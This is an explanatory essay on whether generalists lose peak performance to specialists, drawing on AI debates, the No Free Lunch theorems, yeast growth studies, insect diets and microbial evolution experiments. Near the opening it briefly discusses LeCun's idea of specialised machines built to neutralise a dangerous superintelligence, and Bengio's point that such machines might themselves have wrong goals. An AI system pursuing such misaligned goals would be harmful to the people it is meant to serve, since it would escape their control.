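# Generalists and Specialists: Does Breadth Cost Peak Performance in Biology, Firms, Computing and AI?

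## The claim that breadth costs peak performance

A generalist is an organism, firm, machine or model that performs many tasks or lives in many conditions. A specialist performs one task or a narrow group of tasks, or lives in few conditions. Ecologists, economists, chip designers and AI researchers have each asked whether breadth lowers peak performance, which is the best result reached on a single task rather than the average over many. The idea that it does is familiar from the saying "jack of all trades, master of none" and from the example of a Swiss Army knife, which opens cans less well than a can opener. Researchers use the word "tradeoff" for cases where the ability to do other tasks lowers performance on a given one.

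If breadth always lowers peak performance, a general AI would lose to every specialist at the specialist's own task, which would limit how powerful a single system could become. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Facebook, applied this idea to AI safety in a 2019 exchange with other researchers, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He argued that a second machine, built only to neutralise a dangerous superintelligent one, would win every time with similar computing power, because "specialized machines always beat general ones". Yoshua Bengio, summarising Stuart Russell's side of the exchange, pointed out that such defensive machines would carry weapons and might themselves have the wrong goals, an objection that doesn't address whether specialists always win.

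### The argument of Goldfeder and colleagues

LeCun returned to the premise in February 2026, when he co-authored its fullest recent statement, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). He and his co-authors want the field to give up the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most definitions describe as a machine that can do whatever people can do. They propose aiming instead for a system that can quickly learn to exceed humans at any useful task, and they would measure it by how fast it learns.

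They argue first from finite resources. A system with a fixed supply of energy can direct it to a limited set of tasks or spread it over an unlimited number, but each task's share shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows towards infinity. They then cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s, which they take to mean that no general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. An algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem. So if performance on a task can be improved, a system that concentrates on that task should usually gain more than one that must also devote capacity to unrelated tasks.

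In practice, teaching one model several tasks helps when the tasks share structure, but it can also cause negative transfer, where training on one task makes the model worse at another. This happens when the model lacks the capacity for all the tasks, or when the tasks require conflicting changes to its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Goldfeder and colleagues see the use of models that route each query to a specialised subset of their parameters as an acknowledgment of this problem.

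Parallels from ecology and economics support this claim less than they seem to. The ecological argument is that organisms often get worse elsewhere as they improve in one niche, so natural selection tends to favour those adapted to local conditions. However, biologists have long had trouble finding this trade-off in experiments, and a survey of about a thousand yeast species found little evidence of it. In economics, markets eliminate firms that perform worse than their customers demand, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect the same to happen to AI models that are too expensive or too inaccurate in the domains that matter. But markets remove whatever performs badly, which could as easily be a specialist as a generalist.

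The main empirical evidence is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and set a new standard of accuracy with an architecture and training designed for that one job. From this, Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an AI asked to "fold proteins *and* fold laundry" will not match a protein specialist at proteins unless it recovers specialisation internally, through routing, modules or dedicated submodels. This exception weakens their claim considerably, because an AI with a protein module inside it would still compete with others as a single AI.

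They also reconcile their view with the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods which exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. They accept the lesson and expect that engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein model, but they think the model will still benefit from working only on proteins.

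### The reply of Hassabis and Musk

Part of the dispute was already public before the paper came out. In late 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis uses general intelligence in a looser sense, to mean an architecture that could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer,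 is general in this sense, and Hassabis holds that human brains and today's foundation models (large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks) approximate one.

According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis also conceded that in practice any finite system needs some specialisation around what it is learning. He found it more telling that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

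Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the in-principle claim misses the point because, even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they doubt, finite memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. They write that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots."

Both sides accept that finite systems cannot do everything, and much of their remaining disagreement is about what "general" means. Neither position settles whether a system that covers the tasks people care about must do each of them worse than a specialist. Law, medicine, programming and warfare together take up very little of the space of all possible functions, so a general AI could cover almost none of that space and still beat every specialist that anyone has a reason to build.

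### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied algorithms that search for good solutions. Each algorithm picks candidates one at a time from a finite set and sees a candidate's score only after picking it. They proved that, averaged over every possible assignment of scores to candidates, all algorithms perform equally well after trying the same number of different candidates. On this average, an algorithm that moves towards better solutions does no better than one that moves towards worse ones or picks at random.

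The reason is easiest to see in the theorem's version for learning. Suppose a learner has seen a thousand cases, each labelled "yes" or "no", and must predict the label of the next. Among all the possible ways to label every case that match the first thousand, exactly half give the next case a "yes" and half give it a "no". However the learner makes its predictions, its accuracy on unseen cases therefore averages 50% across all these labellings.

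The theorem applies to specialists as well as generalists, so it doesn't show that breadth reduces peak performance. Even a chess program does no better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem implies only that an algorithm that does well on some set of problems must do correspondingly badly on all the others combined. A broad learner may therefore beat a narrow one on every problem that has ever come up in practice, as long as it does correspondingly worse than the narrow one on problems that never come up.

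Almost all of those other problems are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A random string has no program much shorter than itself, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. At most about one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by eleven bits or more, and each further bit halves that limit. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over data with no pattern, from which no method can learn.

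Real data compress well. Goldblum and colleagues took tables from fields such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks compressed the labels far below the size of random labels, enough to guarantee better-than-chance predictions on new cases. They also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned much higher probability to number sequences with simple rules than to more complex ones, and that untrained language models with random parameters had the same bias. The researchers argue that general-purpose networks have spread because real problems and the networks share a bias towards simplicity.

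Others had reached similar conclusions. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint start from the exact condition under which all algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems. The condition is that shuffling the scores among the candidate solutions to any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet it. For example, shuffling the lengths of delivery routes would generally produce lengths that don't fit any map. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite the theorems as evidence against general-purpose algorithms, and proves that some algorithms do better than others on average when simpler problems are more likely than complicated ones.

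David Wolpert, who proved the original results, agrees that they are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely. But in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) cautions that the uneven distribution of real problems "does not, by itself," determine which algorithm to use. Preferring simple explanations requires an assumption about the world that no theorem provides. This caution is fair, so the case for general learners rests on evidence such as the compression experiments. It does not support the claim that specialists must win, which needs its own evidence about the tasks in question.

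A more recent theorem supports the opposite view. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's excess as the gap between its prediction error on text and the lowest achievable error. If a generalist has no excess on an even mixture of tasks, it has none on any single task, so no specialist can outperform it on that task. This holds because excess cannot be negative, so good results on one task cannot offset bad results on another. A specialist, by contrast, may have discarded distinctions that other tasks need. The theorem assumes a generalist that has already reached the optimum, which no real model has. It implies that any loss of performance comes from whatever limit keeps a generalist short of the optimum, rather than from breadth itself.

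### Where a tradeoff can come from

One such limit is a shared budget. Energy, money, training time or memory that goes to one task is not available for another. *Economy of Minds* (2026) gives a small example from a market in which AI agents bid for the right to work on parts of a financial question. The experimenters added a generalist with access to all four of the market's tools, including company filings search and web search, and expected that it might take over, but specialists kept winning auctions. The paper attributes this to the generalist having to spread its prompt, the written instructions that guide an agent, over everything from the format of tool calls to the checking of figures. This is an interpretation of the auction results. Giving the generalist a longer prompt would test it directly, because a larger budget should remove the disadvantage if the budget is the only cause.

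Conflicting requirements are harder to overcome with extra resources, because a feature that helps with one task harms another. Biologists use the term antagonistic pleiotropy for a single genetic change that helps in one condition and harms in another. In a neural network, the counterpart is two tasks that push the same parameter in opposite directions. Extra resources help only if they let the system keep separate parts for separate tasks, such as two enzymes in an organism or two sets of parameters in a network. Capacity interference is negative transfer that arises because tasks compete for a limited number of parameters, and a larger network can relieve it.

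The decay of unused abilities is easy to mistake for either of these. A population that lives on one food for thousands of generations has no use for the genes for digesting other foods. Mutations damage those genes, selection does not remove the damage, and the population eventually becomes a specialist. Biologists call this mutation accumulation. The population has lost breadth without gaining anything in return, so its narrowness is not evidence that breadth would have held it back. Someone who saw only that it thrives on one food and fails on the rest could conclude that it had traded one ability for the other.

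### Levins's fitness sets

In 1962 the ecologist Richard Levins introduced a way to graph whether a conflict between requirements is mild or severe. For an organism that reproduces in two environments, one wet and one dry, the horizontal axis shows its average number of offspring in the wet environment and the vertical axis shows the average in the dry one. Each feasible type of organism is a point on the graph, and Levins called all these points together the fitness set. Its outer edge is the tradeoff curve, where a type can gain in one environment only by losing in the other.

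Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz (2004), in *Adaptive Walks on Changing Landscapes*, explain how the shape of the curve determines whether compromise or specialisation does best in the simplest case, where overall success is a weighted average of success in the two environments. If the curve bulges outward, a compromise loses little performance, and an intermediate type does best. If it bends inward, a compromise loses a lot in both environments, and a type at one end of the curve does best.

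In a hypothetical example, each specialist scores 1 in its own environment and 0.04 in the other, for an average of 0.52. On an outward-bulging curve, a generalist might score 0.8 in both environments, beating the specialists' average. On an inward-bending curve, it might score only 0.3 in both and fall below that average. Even in the favourable case, the generalist's 0.8 is lower than the 1 each specialist scores in its own environment. Levins's method finds the type with the best overall performance, which may not be the best in any single environment.

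The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) points out that the ordinary average applies when individuals within a generation meet different conditions. When the whole population faces a wet year and then a dry one, its long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which for two years is the square root of the product of the two scores. By that measure each specialist scores 0.2, because one bad year wipes out most of the gains of a good one. The generalist, with 0.3 in both years, now outperforms the specialists on the same inward-bending curve where it did worse under the ordinary average.

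Rueffler and colleagues show that the drawing can fail when a type's success depends on which other types are common, as it does when competitors eat the same food. A population may then evolve towards an intermediate type and later split into two specialists. The drawing also assumes that evolution has carried the population to the edge of the set. Anything still inside the edge, such as a species that has recently moved to a new habitat or a machine that engineers are still improving, can get better at both tasks at once.

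### Two meanings of an equal budget

A fair comparison between a generalist and a specialist must give both the same resources. For AI, the main resource is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Developers first train a base model on a broad body of data, usually by having it predict the next piece of a text. They then adapt it for particular uses, such as answering questions or writing code, in a stage called post-training, which takes less compute. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark for specialisation inside large models, describes the usual route to a practical application as "general-then-specialized".

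"The same resources" can mean two different things, however. The generalist's budget may equal that of one specialist, or it may equal the budgets of all the specialists combined. A simple formula shows how much hangs on the choice. Suppose that a generalist with budget *G* learns *n* tasks, and that a fraction *s* of its learning is useful to all of them, as a grasp of English grammar is to both legal and medical work. The shared part counts in full for every task and the rest divides evenly, so the effective budget per task is

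*G*(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

With ten tasks and half of the learning shared, the generalist has an effective budget of 0.55*G* per task. If *G* equals one specialist's budget, the generalist falls well short of the specialists on every task and would need about 1.8 times that budget to match them. If *G* equals the combined budgets of all ten specialists, the generalist has 5.5 times as much for each task as that task's specialist. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *s*, with one specialist's budget as the unit.

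| Fraction of learning that is shared (*s*) | Effective budget per task if *G* = one specialist's budget | Effective budget per task if *G* = all ten budgets combined | Budget the generalist needs to match each specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 3.25 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 1.1 |

A generalist whose budget equals the specialists' combined budget still ties with them even when the tasks share nothing, so dilution alone cannot make it lose. If the specialists win, the likely cause is interference between the tasks, though one should first check that the specialists did not have better data or a better design.

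The argument from finite energy can also be answered with this formula. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the effective budget per task falls towards *sG*, which is zero only if the tasks have nothing in common. That is the case for all computable problems taken together, but not for most human work.

This arithmetic is simplified. Real tasks need different amounts of compute, some pairs share more than others, and doubling the compute seldom doubles performance. But it does show how much LeCun's 2019 claim depends on its condition that a machine built only to neutralise a general AI has the advantage "if given similar amounts of computing resources". In the illustration, twice the compute would be enough for the general AI to overcome that advantage.

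## A thousand yeast species: do generalists grow more slowly?

Yeasts are single-celled fungi. Some species grow on only two or three foods and others on a dozen or more, so they offer a direct test of whether generalists grow more slowly. In *Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth across Saccharomycotina yeasts*, Opulente, LaBella and colleagues (2024) ran this test on nearly every known species of Saccharomycotina, a group about 400 million years old that includes baker's yeast. They assembled the genomes of 1,154 strains from 1,051 species and measured the growth of 853 of these strains.

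The team expected a tradeoff. Chris Hittinger, one of its leaders, explained in the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *These Jacks-of-all-trades are masters, too* that specialists should do better on the foods they specialise in, and generalists should do less well because they eat everything. He said the result "really, really surprised us."

### How the researchers measured breadth and speed

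The researchers tested each strain three times on each of 18 carbon sources, most of them sugars, and 6 nitrogen sources. Every two hours for a week, an instrument recorded how cloudy each culture was, which indicates how many cells it contains. The researchers calculated growth rates from these readings. On average, a strain could use 8 of the carbon sources and 2 of the nitrogen sources.

The researchers compared the number of carbon sources each strain could use with the number expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the table of results 1,000 times. They classed a strain as a generalist if it could use significantly more carbon sources than expected and as a specialist if it could use significantly fewer. This gave 95 generalists, 110 specialists and 648 strains in between. The median generalist could use 12 carbon sources and the median specialist 4.

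A generalist got no extra food or time for its extra abilities, so its budget equalled that of a single specialist.

### Generalists grew faster

For each food, the researchers sorted the growth rates into the fastest quarter, the slowest quarter and the middle half. If breadth made no difference, about 25% of each group's rates would fall in the fastest quarter and 25% in the slowest.

| Growth rates compared | Quarter | Specialists | Generalists |
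|---|---|---|---|
| On every food a strain could use | Fastest | 14% | 33% |
| On every food a strain could use | Slowest | 38% | 19% |
| Only on each strain's best food | Fastest | 9% | 43% |
| Only on each strain's best food | Slowest | 42% | 14% |

Because a specialist might excel at one food and do poorly on the rest, the researchers looked separately at best foods and found that the generalists' lead grew. They also compared each specialist's growth on its best food with that of non-specialists on the same food, and the results were similar. No specialist was the fastest yeast on any of the 18 foods.

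The percentages overstate the strength of the evidence, because related species inherit their diets and growth rates from common ancestors. One order of yeasts contained 53 generalists and 9 specialists, and another contained 3 generalists and 33 specialists. A few ancient differences between orders could therefore account for much of the gap.

When Opulente and colleagues corrected for the family tree, yeasts with broader diets did not grow significantly more slowly on any food. They still grew faster on glucose, fructose, mannose, galactose and myo-inositol, but only slightly. Each additional food in a strain's diet was associated with an increase of 0.001 to 0.002 in its growth rate, so the median generalist's rate would be at most about 0.016 higher than the median specialist's. By comparison, the related species *Candida parapsilosis* and *Candida tropicalis* grew on glucose at rates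 of 0.042 and 0.124. Diet breadth is therefore a poor predictor of how fast a particular yeast will grow.

The yeasts also showed no trade-off between carbon breadth and nitrogen breadth. Only one carbon generalist was a nitrogen specialist, and only two carbon specialists were nitrogen generalists, far fewer than expected by chance.

### How yeasts become specialists

Opulente and colleagues trace the differences in diet to genes. Each additional carbon source that a strain can use goes with about 36 more genes. By that figure, the median generalist has about 290 more genes than the median specialist, roughly 5% of the 5,900 in an average yeast. Using only the presence or absence of genes, a machine-learning program correctly classified 89% of generalists and 88% of specialists.

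The most informative gene encodes part of complex I, a group of proteins that helps cells extract energy from food. This gene was present in 95% of generalists and 29% of specialists.

They also reconstructed how diets changed across the yeast family tree. Yeasts have repeatedly lost the ability to use particular foods, but generalist lineages have tended to keep these abilities and sometimes gained new ones. The genus *Hanseniaspora*, in which 10 of 14 strains are specialists, has lost many genes, including some for using carbon and for repairing DNA.

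This history suggests that specialists lost abilities, perhaps through mutation accumulation, without growing measurably faster in return. On Levins's graph, such a specialist lies inside the fitness set rather than on its edge.

However, this correlation doesn't show that eating more foods makes a yeast grow faster, because something else could cause both. The researchers suggest that complex I may widen the diet and speed up growth. A lineage that loses many genes may also lose breadth and speed together.

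A later analysis of the same 1,154 genomes, *Unique trajectory of gene family evolution from genomic analysis* (2025), also links gene loss to narrow diets. Yeast lineages that evolved faster lost more genes and ended up with narrower diets than their slower-evolving relatives. Despite losing more genes, they also split into new species at a higher rate.

If breadth has no downside, it is unclear why not all yeasts are generalists. One possibility is that accumulated mutations keep turning generalists into specialists. Hittinger said, "I'm not sure that we've answered that question yet."

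*Saccharomycotina yeasts defy long-standing macroecological patterns* reports that carbon specialists have smaller geographic ranges. A narrow diet may prevent a species from spreading, but a species confined to a few habitats may also lose the genes for using foods it doesn't find there, so the pattern alone doesn't show which came first.

### What growth rate leaves out

Specialists may also have advantages that the experiment did not measure. It recorded how fast each strain grew alone under laboratory conditions, which differ from those in soil, tree bark or an insect's gut. A yeast could grow slowly and still do well in nature by producing more cells from the same amount of sugar, poisoning its competitors or surviving longer without food. Opulente and colleagues think tradeoffs probably exist in natural habitats, and suggest looking for them under different temperatures, oxygen levels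 and degrees of competition.

Some specialists thrive in particular places. *Hanseniaspora* species outgrow baker's yeast on ripe grapes and early in fermentation, despite the genes they have lost. *Candida glabrata* could use only 2 of the 18 carbon sources but is a successful human pathogen. Childers and Usher (2024), in *Is metabolic generalism the Breakfast of Champions for pathogenic Candida species?*, use this species as a guide to which metabolic abilities a yeast needs to survive in the body.

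How well yeasts survive without food could affect whether generalists or specialists dominate. *Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles* (2026) models microbes that receive food in occasional bursts and starve in between. In the model, microbes that grow faster when food is plentiful die faster when it runs out. With the same tradeoff between foods, either generalists or specialists could dominate, depending on the average growth rate and on how strongly growth raised the death rate. The model assumes this link between growth and death, so it is not evidence that specialist yeasts survive famine better. But it shows that ranking yeasts by growth rate may not predict which would dominate in nature.

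The choice of foods could also have favoured generalists. A yeast adapted to a substance outside the list of 18 would appear both narrow and slow, because the researchers never measured its growth on its best food. Slow growth could make a yeast look like a specialist if its growth on poor foods was too faint to detect, though the week-long measurements reduce this risk.

### A tradeoff that comparisons between species can hide

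Even with a perfect measure of performance, a comparison between species could miss a trade-off, because breadth could slow growth within each species while the broadest species still grew fastest. Suppose yeast A eats 12 foods and grows at a rate of 0.12, but would grow at 0.13 if it gave up four of them. Yeast B eats 4 foods and grows at 0.06, but would slow to 0.05 if it gained four. Four extra foods reduce each yeast's growth rate by 0.01, yet A has both the broader diet and the faster growth, perhaps because its metabolism is better overall.

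A hidden cost of this kind would support the claim that breadth lowers performance when all else is equal, but not LeCun's stronger claim that specialists always beat generalists, because A still outgrows B.

Comparing closely related strains reduces the problem, since they differ in fewer other ways. Baker's yeast normally uses up its glucose before switching to other sugars, and growth pauses while it makes the proteins needed to switch. According to a review, *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs*, some strains in the same genus switch with little or no pause but grow more slowly on glucose than laboratory strains do. These strains keep their genes for digesting galactose partly switched on, which uses resources that could otherwise go to growth. This is a real trade-off between fast growth on glucose and readiness to change foods quickly, but a yeast can have a broad diet without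 that readiness.

*Coevolution Trumps Pleiotropy* (Opulente, Morales and colleagues, 2013) looked for a different sign of tradeoffs in 488 strains of the same genus. It tested whether gaining the ability to use one carbon source was linked to losing another, and found that the strains had gained and lost most of them independently. The test covered only whether a strain could use a carbon source, so it would have missed slower growth.

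### The search for tradeoffs in plant-eating insects

Biologists have spent decades looking within single insect species for costs of being a generalist. They have described about half a million species of plant-eating insects, most of which feed on only a few kinds of plant. The usual explanation for these narrow diets was antagonistic pleiotropy, in which gene variants that help an insect live on one plant make it worse at living on another.

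A common test is to split young insect siblings between two host plants and measure how well they do on each. Researchers repeat this with many families. If there is a tradeoff, families that do well on the first plant should do badly on the second.

Forister, Dyer and colleagues (2012) reviewed the results in *Revisiting the evolution of ecological specialization, with emphasis on insect–plant interactions*. The correlation between performance on the two plants was nearly always positive or indistinguishable from zero. Some families were more vigorous than others on both plants. Douglas Futuyma and Gabriel Moreno had suggested in an influential 1988 review that these genetic tradeoffs might be uncommon. Forister and colleagues concluded that later work supported this, and that simple tradeoffs are "either rare or difficult to detect."

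The second possibility is serious because differences in vigour between families can hide a tradeoff, just as differences in metabolism between yeast species can. A few harmful genes might be enough to stop an insect from doing its best on both plants. Most of the tests also used weak designs and measured only young insects. Adults of one leaf-mining fly species chose plants that let them lay more eggs, a benefit that a test of the young would have missed.

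A later review, *What We Don't Know About Diet-Breadth Evolution in Herbivorous Insects* (Hardy, Kaczvinsky and colleagues, 2020), found clearer trade-offs in some physical traits. Some stick insects have a colour that hides them from birds on one plant but exposes them on another. Soapberry bugs feed through a tube-like mouthpart, and those with a short tube do better on some plants and worse on others. More food would not remove these conflicts, because an insect has only one colour at a time and one mouthpart.

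Many milkweeds contain a poison that disables a protein insects need. Some insects that eat these plants have extra copies of the gene for this protein. The copies have taken on different functions, which reduces the conflict between resisting the poison and performing the protein's normal function.

The best evidence that specialists perform better comes from Rothwell and Holeski's 2020 analysis of pooled experiments, which found that specialist insects tend to grow faster than generalists on plants that both eat, the opposite of the yeast result. Hardy and colleagues note that most of the insects were moths and butterflies, that the analysis did not correct for relatedness, and that researchers have found no consistent difference in survival or number of offspring. One possible cause of the faster growth is more efficient detoxification. Among butterflies that eat plants containing a particular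 class of poisons, specialists have detoxifying enzymes that work more efficiently but on fewer poisons. However, detoxification usually uses little of an insect's energy, so better enzymes may not affect growth much.

Insects can also become specialists even when doing better on one plant doesn't make them worse on others. If most of a population lives on one plant, selection mainly improves performance on that plant, even when the same genes help somewhat on others. Insects that seek out the common plant then do better than those that don't, and the population's diet narrows.

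Breadth may instead make it harder to choose a plant. An insect that accepts many plants has more to tell apart, and in experiments with aphids, specialists chose suitable hosts faster and more accurately. This could be a disadvantage of breadth, since a slow choice gives predators more time to attack. But Hardy and colleagues point out that specialists may choose well because a bad choice harms them more, in which case their skill would be a result of specialisation.

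This literature does not support the way Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue for specialised AI. They cite Forister and colleagues as saying that a generalist never has the ideal combination of genes for any one environment. Forister and colleagues present that as the traditional assumption, and explain in the next paragraph that experiments have mostly failed to confirm it. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite Futuyma and Moreno's review for the claim that organisms face persistent tradeoffs, although the review raised doubts about how common such tradeoffs are in insects' use of plants.

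## Microbes evolved in constant and in changing conditions

Evolution experiments avoid the main weakness of comparisons between species because their populations descend from a single ancestor. The populations start with the same metabolism, so any later difference in breadth or growth must have arisen during the experiment. Microbes suit this work because they go through several generations a day, and researchers can freeze samples and later compare descendants with their ancestors.

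The best-known experiment of this kind began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day, the laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid in which glucose is the only food the ancestor can use, and the cells double six or seven times before the next move. After 20,000 generations, all 12 populations had become better at living on glucose, and their fitness, measured in competition with the ancestor, had risen by about 70%. Researchers wanted to know whether the populations had become worse at living on other foods, and if so, why.

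### What each mechanism predicts

Under antagonistic pleiotropy, the same mutations that improve growth on glucose impair other abilities. The lines improved fastest in the first few thousand generations, so most losses should appear then. Different lines should also lose the same abilities, because they often improve through changes to the same genes.

Under mutation accumulation, the damage comes from other mutations that neither help nor harm growth on glucose. These should build up at a steady rate and harm different abilities in different lines. They should also build up much faster in "mutators", lines with faulty DNA repair. Several of the 12 populations became mutators during the experiment, and their mutation rates rose about 100-fold.

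Cooper (2000) tested these predictions in a dissertation supervised by Lenski, *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, and the two published the central results in *Nature* the same year. Cooper put cells on plates whose wells contained 95 different foods and a dye that indicates how actively cells respire. Sixty-four of the foods gave useful results. After 2,000 generations, the 12 lines as a group had declined on nine foods. By 10,000 generations they had declined on 16, and that number did not rise over the next 10,000.

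These early, shared losses looked like antagonistic pleiotropy. Three lines had been mutators for most of the experiment, but surprisingly, their diets were not significantly narrower than those of the other lines. Cooper estimated that a line with the ancestor's mutation rate would accumulate about 25 neutral mutations in 10,000 generations, perhaps one of which would change a result on the plates. The two lines that had been mutators longest should have had 70 or more neutral mutations each.

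Ribose, a sugar, gave the clearest evidence of a tradeoff. All 12 lines lost the ability to use it within 2,000 generations, through deletions that gave cells a small advantage on glucose. But these deletions occur unusually often, so selection only partly explains why every line had them.

### Measuring growth instead of respiration

Leiby and Marx (2014) used a different measurement and reached the opposite conclusion in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*. They first repeated the dye test on samples from 20,000 and 50,000 generations and found similar declines. But the test also showed a decline on glucose, where every other measurement showed that the lines had improved. The cultures had apparently become worse at changing the dye's colour, regardless of the food. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the dye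 indicated respiration even though the cells did not grow.

Leiby and Marx therefore used a robotic system to measure growth rates in shaken cultures, which were closer to the conditions in which the lines had evolved. They mostly chose foods on which the earlier study had found shared declines, which should have made them more likely to find losses. The table shows how many combinations of strain and food had faster or slower growth than the ancestor's.

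| Strains | Generation | Faster than ancestor | Slower than ancestor | Share slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 20,000 | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| Mutators | 20,000 | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| Normal mutation rate | 50,000 | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| Mutators | 50,000 | 39 | 115 | 75% |

After 50,000 generations on glucose, strains with normal mutation rates still grew faster than their ancestor on most of the foods tested. Only the mutators, strains with high mutation rates, grew much worse on other foods, and most of that decline came after generation 20,000. Five of the seven mutator strains had declined on almost every other food. One of the two exceptions had become a mutator late, and the other fed on material from dead cells, so it was still using a range of foods.

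Random mutations tend to make proteins less stable, and unstable proteins work better at lower temperatures, so Leiby and Marx also tested for this damage by growing the strains at 30°C instead of the usual 37°C. Cooling restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases where a mutator from generation 50,000 had lost the ability to use a food, compared with 6 of 23 such cases among the other strains. Mutators from generation 20,000 showed no such sensitivity to heat, so faulty DNA repair did not cause it directly. The sensitivity probably came from the mutations that had built up since.

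Bacteria can improve on foods they are never given because some mutations that help cells take in glucose also help them take in other sugars. The cells also release acetate, and they run out of glucose within a few hours of each transfer, so acetate is one of the few foods available for the rest of the day. Growth on acetate improved more consistently than growth on any other alternative food. The lines' niche was therefore slightly broader than the experiment's design suggests.

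The growth data do not rule out antagonistic pleiotropy. Tradeoffs need not cause the same losses in every line, because lines that adapt through different mutations may lose different abilities. Leiby and Marx note that the only sure way to identify the cause of a loss is to engineer single mutations into the ancestor and measure their effects. The contrast between mutators and other strains is still strong evidence, because both had adapted to the same food for the same time.

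In *The Origins of Specialization* (2014), a commentary on the new results, Cooper accepted that growth rate is a better measure than the dye and that mutation accumulation was turning the mutators into specialists. Cooper still attributed some early losses to tradeoffs, including the lines' weaker growth above 40°C and below 20°C.

Some tradeoffs are clear. Cooper's dissertation describes experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which Sol Spiegelman's group selected a virus for fast copying and supplied the enzyme that copies it. The virus lost 83% of its genome and the ability to infect cells. A shorter genome takes less time to copy, so here the loss of other abilities directly increased copying speed.

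*E. coli* faced no such conflict with most foods, and a line could get better at using glucose without getting worse at using them. But no line in Lenski's experiment evolved on many foods, so we can't learn from it whether such a line would have used glucose as well as the others did.

### Generalists that evolved in alternating conditions

To find out whether breadth lowers peak performance, researchers keep some lines of microbes in one condition, keep some in a second, and alternate the rest between the two. They then test every line in both conditions. If breadth doesn't lower peak performance, the alternating lines should do as well in each condition as the lines that evolved only in that condition.

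In the 1990s, Xavier Reboud and Graham Bell experimented with *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga that can live by photosynthesis in the light or on dissolved food in the dark. Generalists evolved when light and dark alternated. *The incidental response to uniform natural selection* describes 240 lines that came from mainly photosynthetic ancestors and lived in constant darkness for several hundred generations. All of them adapted to the dark, and all were impaired in the light. In 2002 Rees Kassen reviewed experiments of this type and found that niche breadth usually evolves to match the variety of conditions.

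An experiment can show that generalists evolve without showing that they match specialists. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*, for example, classed an *E. coli* strain as a generalist if its growth rate had risen significantly at both 15°C and 43°C. A strain could meet this standard and still grow much more slowly at each temperature than the specialists for that temperature.

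All the lines in such an experiment usually have the same total time budget, so a line that alternates between two conditions spends only about half as long in each as a specialist spends in its one condition. If the alternating line performs worse than the specialists, this could simply be because it had less time to adapt to each condition.

Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran one of the largest comparisons, reported in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes*. They followed 448 lineages of baker's yeast for 50 days, or about 500 generations. Each lineage carried a DNA barcode that let the researchers count it by sequencing. Some lineages lived at a constant level of salt or copper, while others switched between two levels every day. In the treatment with the widest swings, yeast spent one day without the chemical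 and the next at 80% of the dose lethal to its ancestor.

Yeast showed a clear trade-off with salt but not with copper. Yeast that evolved in high salt became less fit without salt, and yeast that evolved without salt became less fit in high salt. But yeast that evolved without copper often became fitter in high copper as well, and yeast that evolved in high copper did not become less fit without it.

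Most of the lineages that alternated between environments became compromises, but a few became generalists that outperformed specialists in the specialists' own environments. Fasanello and colleagues suggest that switching conditions may lead a population through genetic changes that selection in one constant environment would not favour, and so to a better solution that specialists rarely reach. With hundreds of lineages, some will do well by luck, so these rare cases show that a generalist can match specialists but not that it usually will.

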